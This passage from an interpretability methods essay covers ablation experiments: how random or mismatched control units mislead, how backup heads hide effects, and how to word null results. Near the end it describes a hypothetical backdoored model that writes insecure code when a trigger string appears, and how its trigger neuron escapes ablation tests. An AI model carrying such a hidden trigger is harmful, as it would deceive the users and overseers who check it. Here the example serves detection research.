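Ablating a group of units is more likely to change a network's output if the units are active. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Much Easier Said Than Done* with four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class of image, they measured the selectivity and magnitude of every unit in a layer. Selectivity was the difference between the unit's average activation on that class and on other classes, and magnitude was its average activation overall. They sorted the layer's units into 16 groups of equal size by these two measures, zeroed one group at a time, and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking.

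In all four networks, zeroing the group of units that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, it moved "bookcase" down nearly 300 places. Selectivity or activity alone predicted the damage less well. The pattern is clearest in the older networks, because other groups also mattered in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, and the researchers tested only eight classes outside AlexNet.

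Some units were much less active on the target class than on others. A linear probe could use these units to recognise the class, but zeroing them did not affect the network's ability to recognise it. We would expect this from the formula in the first section. If a unit's activation is already close to zero on pictures of bookcases, setting it to zero changes little on those pictures, although a probe can still use the low activation as evidence of the class.

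Random control units can therefore make an ordinary target look special. Suppose a researcher suspects that ten neurons in a layer handle dates. All ten are live, and she compares zeroing them with zeroing ten random neurons from the same layer, where 70% of the neurons are dead. On average, only three of her controls are live. There is a 15% chance that at most one is live, and a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) that all ten are dead and zeroing them has no effect. Suppose also that every live neuron in this layer matters equally, so that zeroing any one of them raises the loss by 0.01 nats, and that these increases add up. Zeroing the target group then raises the loss by 0.10 nats and zeroing the controls raises it by about 0.03, which makes the target look three times as important as the controls.

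Drawing controls from the same layer removes differences between layers, but it doesn't solve this problem, because in a layer where most units are dead, the controls would be mostly dead too. In the GPT-2 study, zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.051 for heads from the same layers and 0.029 for random heads.

A better control writes about as much and as often as the target on the evaluation inputs. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* matched each latent with others from the same autoencoder that had similar firing rates and activation sizes. Its ablation test supported 45% of the selected latents and 0.5% of the controls. However, the test may have favoured the selected latents, because the researchers chose controls associated with different tokens and then scored them on the selected latent's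 token. A control could have a similar firing rate overall and still be silent at nearly all the scored positions.

The data used for matching can also differ from the data used for the ablation. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an irrelevant latent's direction. In 3.8% of responses, the model explicitly started over and gave a better answer. Zeroing 26 latents that they had linked to this behaviour reduced the share to 2.8%. When they instead zeroed random latents with similar firing frequencies and average activations, the share was 4.2%, not significantly different from the original 3.8%.

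McKenzie and colleagues measured those frequencies and averages on ordinary responses, without steering. The 26 latents were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in baseline responses. If the controls did not become similarly more active, zeroing them removed less activity than zeroing the target latents did. Matching the controls on steered responses would have made the comparison fairer.

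Other researchers match the size of the edit instead of the unit's normal activity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) moved neurons it classified as specific to one language away from their average activations in Llama 3.1 8B. It then moved random neurons by the same number of standard deviations, which did only about 1% as much damage. But a standard deviation is tiny for a neuron that hardly varies, and zero for a dead one. If many of the random neurons were nearly silent, the control edit was much weaker than it seems.

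*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) shows why researchers should measure the size of control edits after making them. The paper reports swapping information between inputs along a target direction and along control directions in three language models. The control edits were less than half as large as the target edit, which could explain why they had almost no effect. In another test, where the edits were of similar size, a control direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the target's effect in Llama-3.2-3B.

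If no similar unit is available, the researcher can change the model's vector by the same amount, at the same positions, in a random direction. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses controls of this kind to find out how much of an ablation's effect any disturbance of that size would cause. For a vacuous null, the matching disturbance has size zero, so the comparison gives no information about the unit.

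### Nulls from live units, and silent units that matter

A live unit can also give a null result for the reasons in the first section: redundancy, compensation by later layers or an insensitive measurement. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that GPT-2 Small uses to write the correct name in sentences about two people. The model's preference for the correct name, a logit gap of 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Counting restarted answers would be an insensitive measurement for the models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, including Llama-3.3-70B. These models never restarted an answer in 7,892 responses without steering, so zeroing the 26 latents in those responses could not have made restarts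 rarer, however active the latents were.

Measuring only the intact model can also miss backup heads, which may do almost nothing until the main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. To distinguish them, they ablate each candidate both in the intact model and with the main heads removed, and look for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect in the second case. This identified the known backup heads much better than scores from the intact model did.

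Some units may also respond only to a trigger. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular string. A neuron that detects the string could output zero on millions of ordinary sentences, so ablating it there would change nothing. It could still control the model's behaviour when the string appears. Only a proof that covers the trigger, or a test that includes it, could rule out such a neuron.

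### How to word the result

A report of a null result should include enough of the recording for readers to tell whether the output could have changed. For a vacuous null, a researcher might write:

> Zeroing neuron 812 in layer 3 did not change the output on 200 prompts. The neuron's activation was already exactly zero at all 4,000 positions edited, so zeroing it could not change the output. The result does not show whether the model uses this neuron on other inputs.

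For a diluted effect, the number of affected tokens should appear next to the average:

> Zeroing latent 5,310 raised the average loss by 0.001 nats over 100,000 tokens. The latent fired on 200 of these tokens, where the loss rose by 0.5 nats on average (95% interval 0.4 to 0.6). In each text, the loss did not change before the latent first fired.

An informative null needs the size of the edit, the uncertainty in the result and a positive control:

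> Zeroing head 7 in layer 12 changed its output at all 4,000 positions, typically by 2% of the residual stream's length. The log-probability of the correct answer changed by −0.002 nats on average (95% interval −0.010 to 0.006). Zeroing a similarly active head that earlier experiments had linked to this task lowered the log-probability by 0.20 nats. On prompts like these, zeroing head 7 is unlikely to lower the average by more than 0.01 nats. Other heads may have compensated for its removal.
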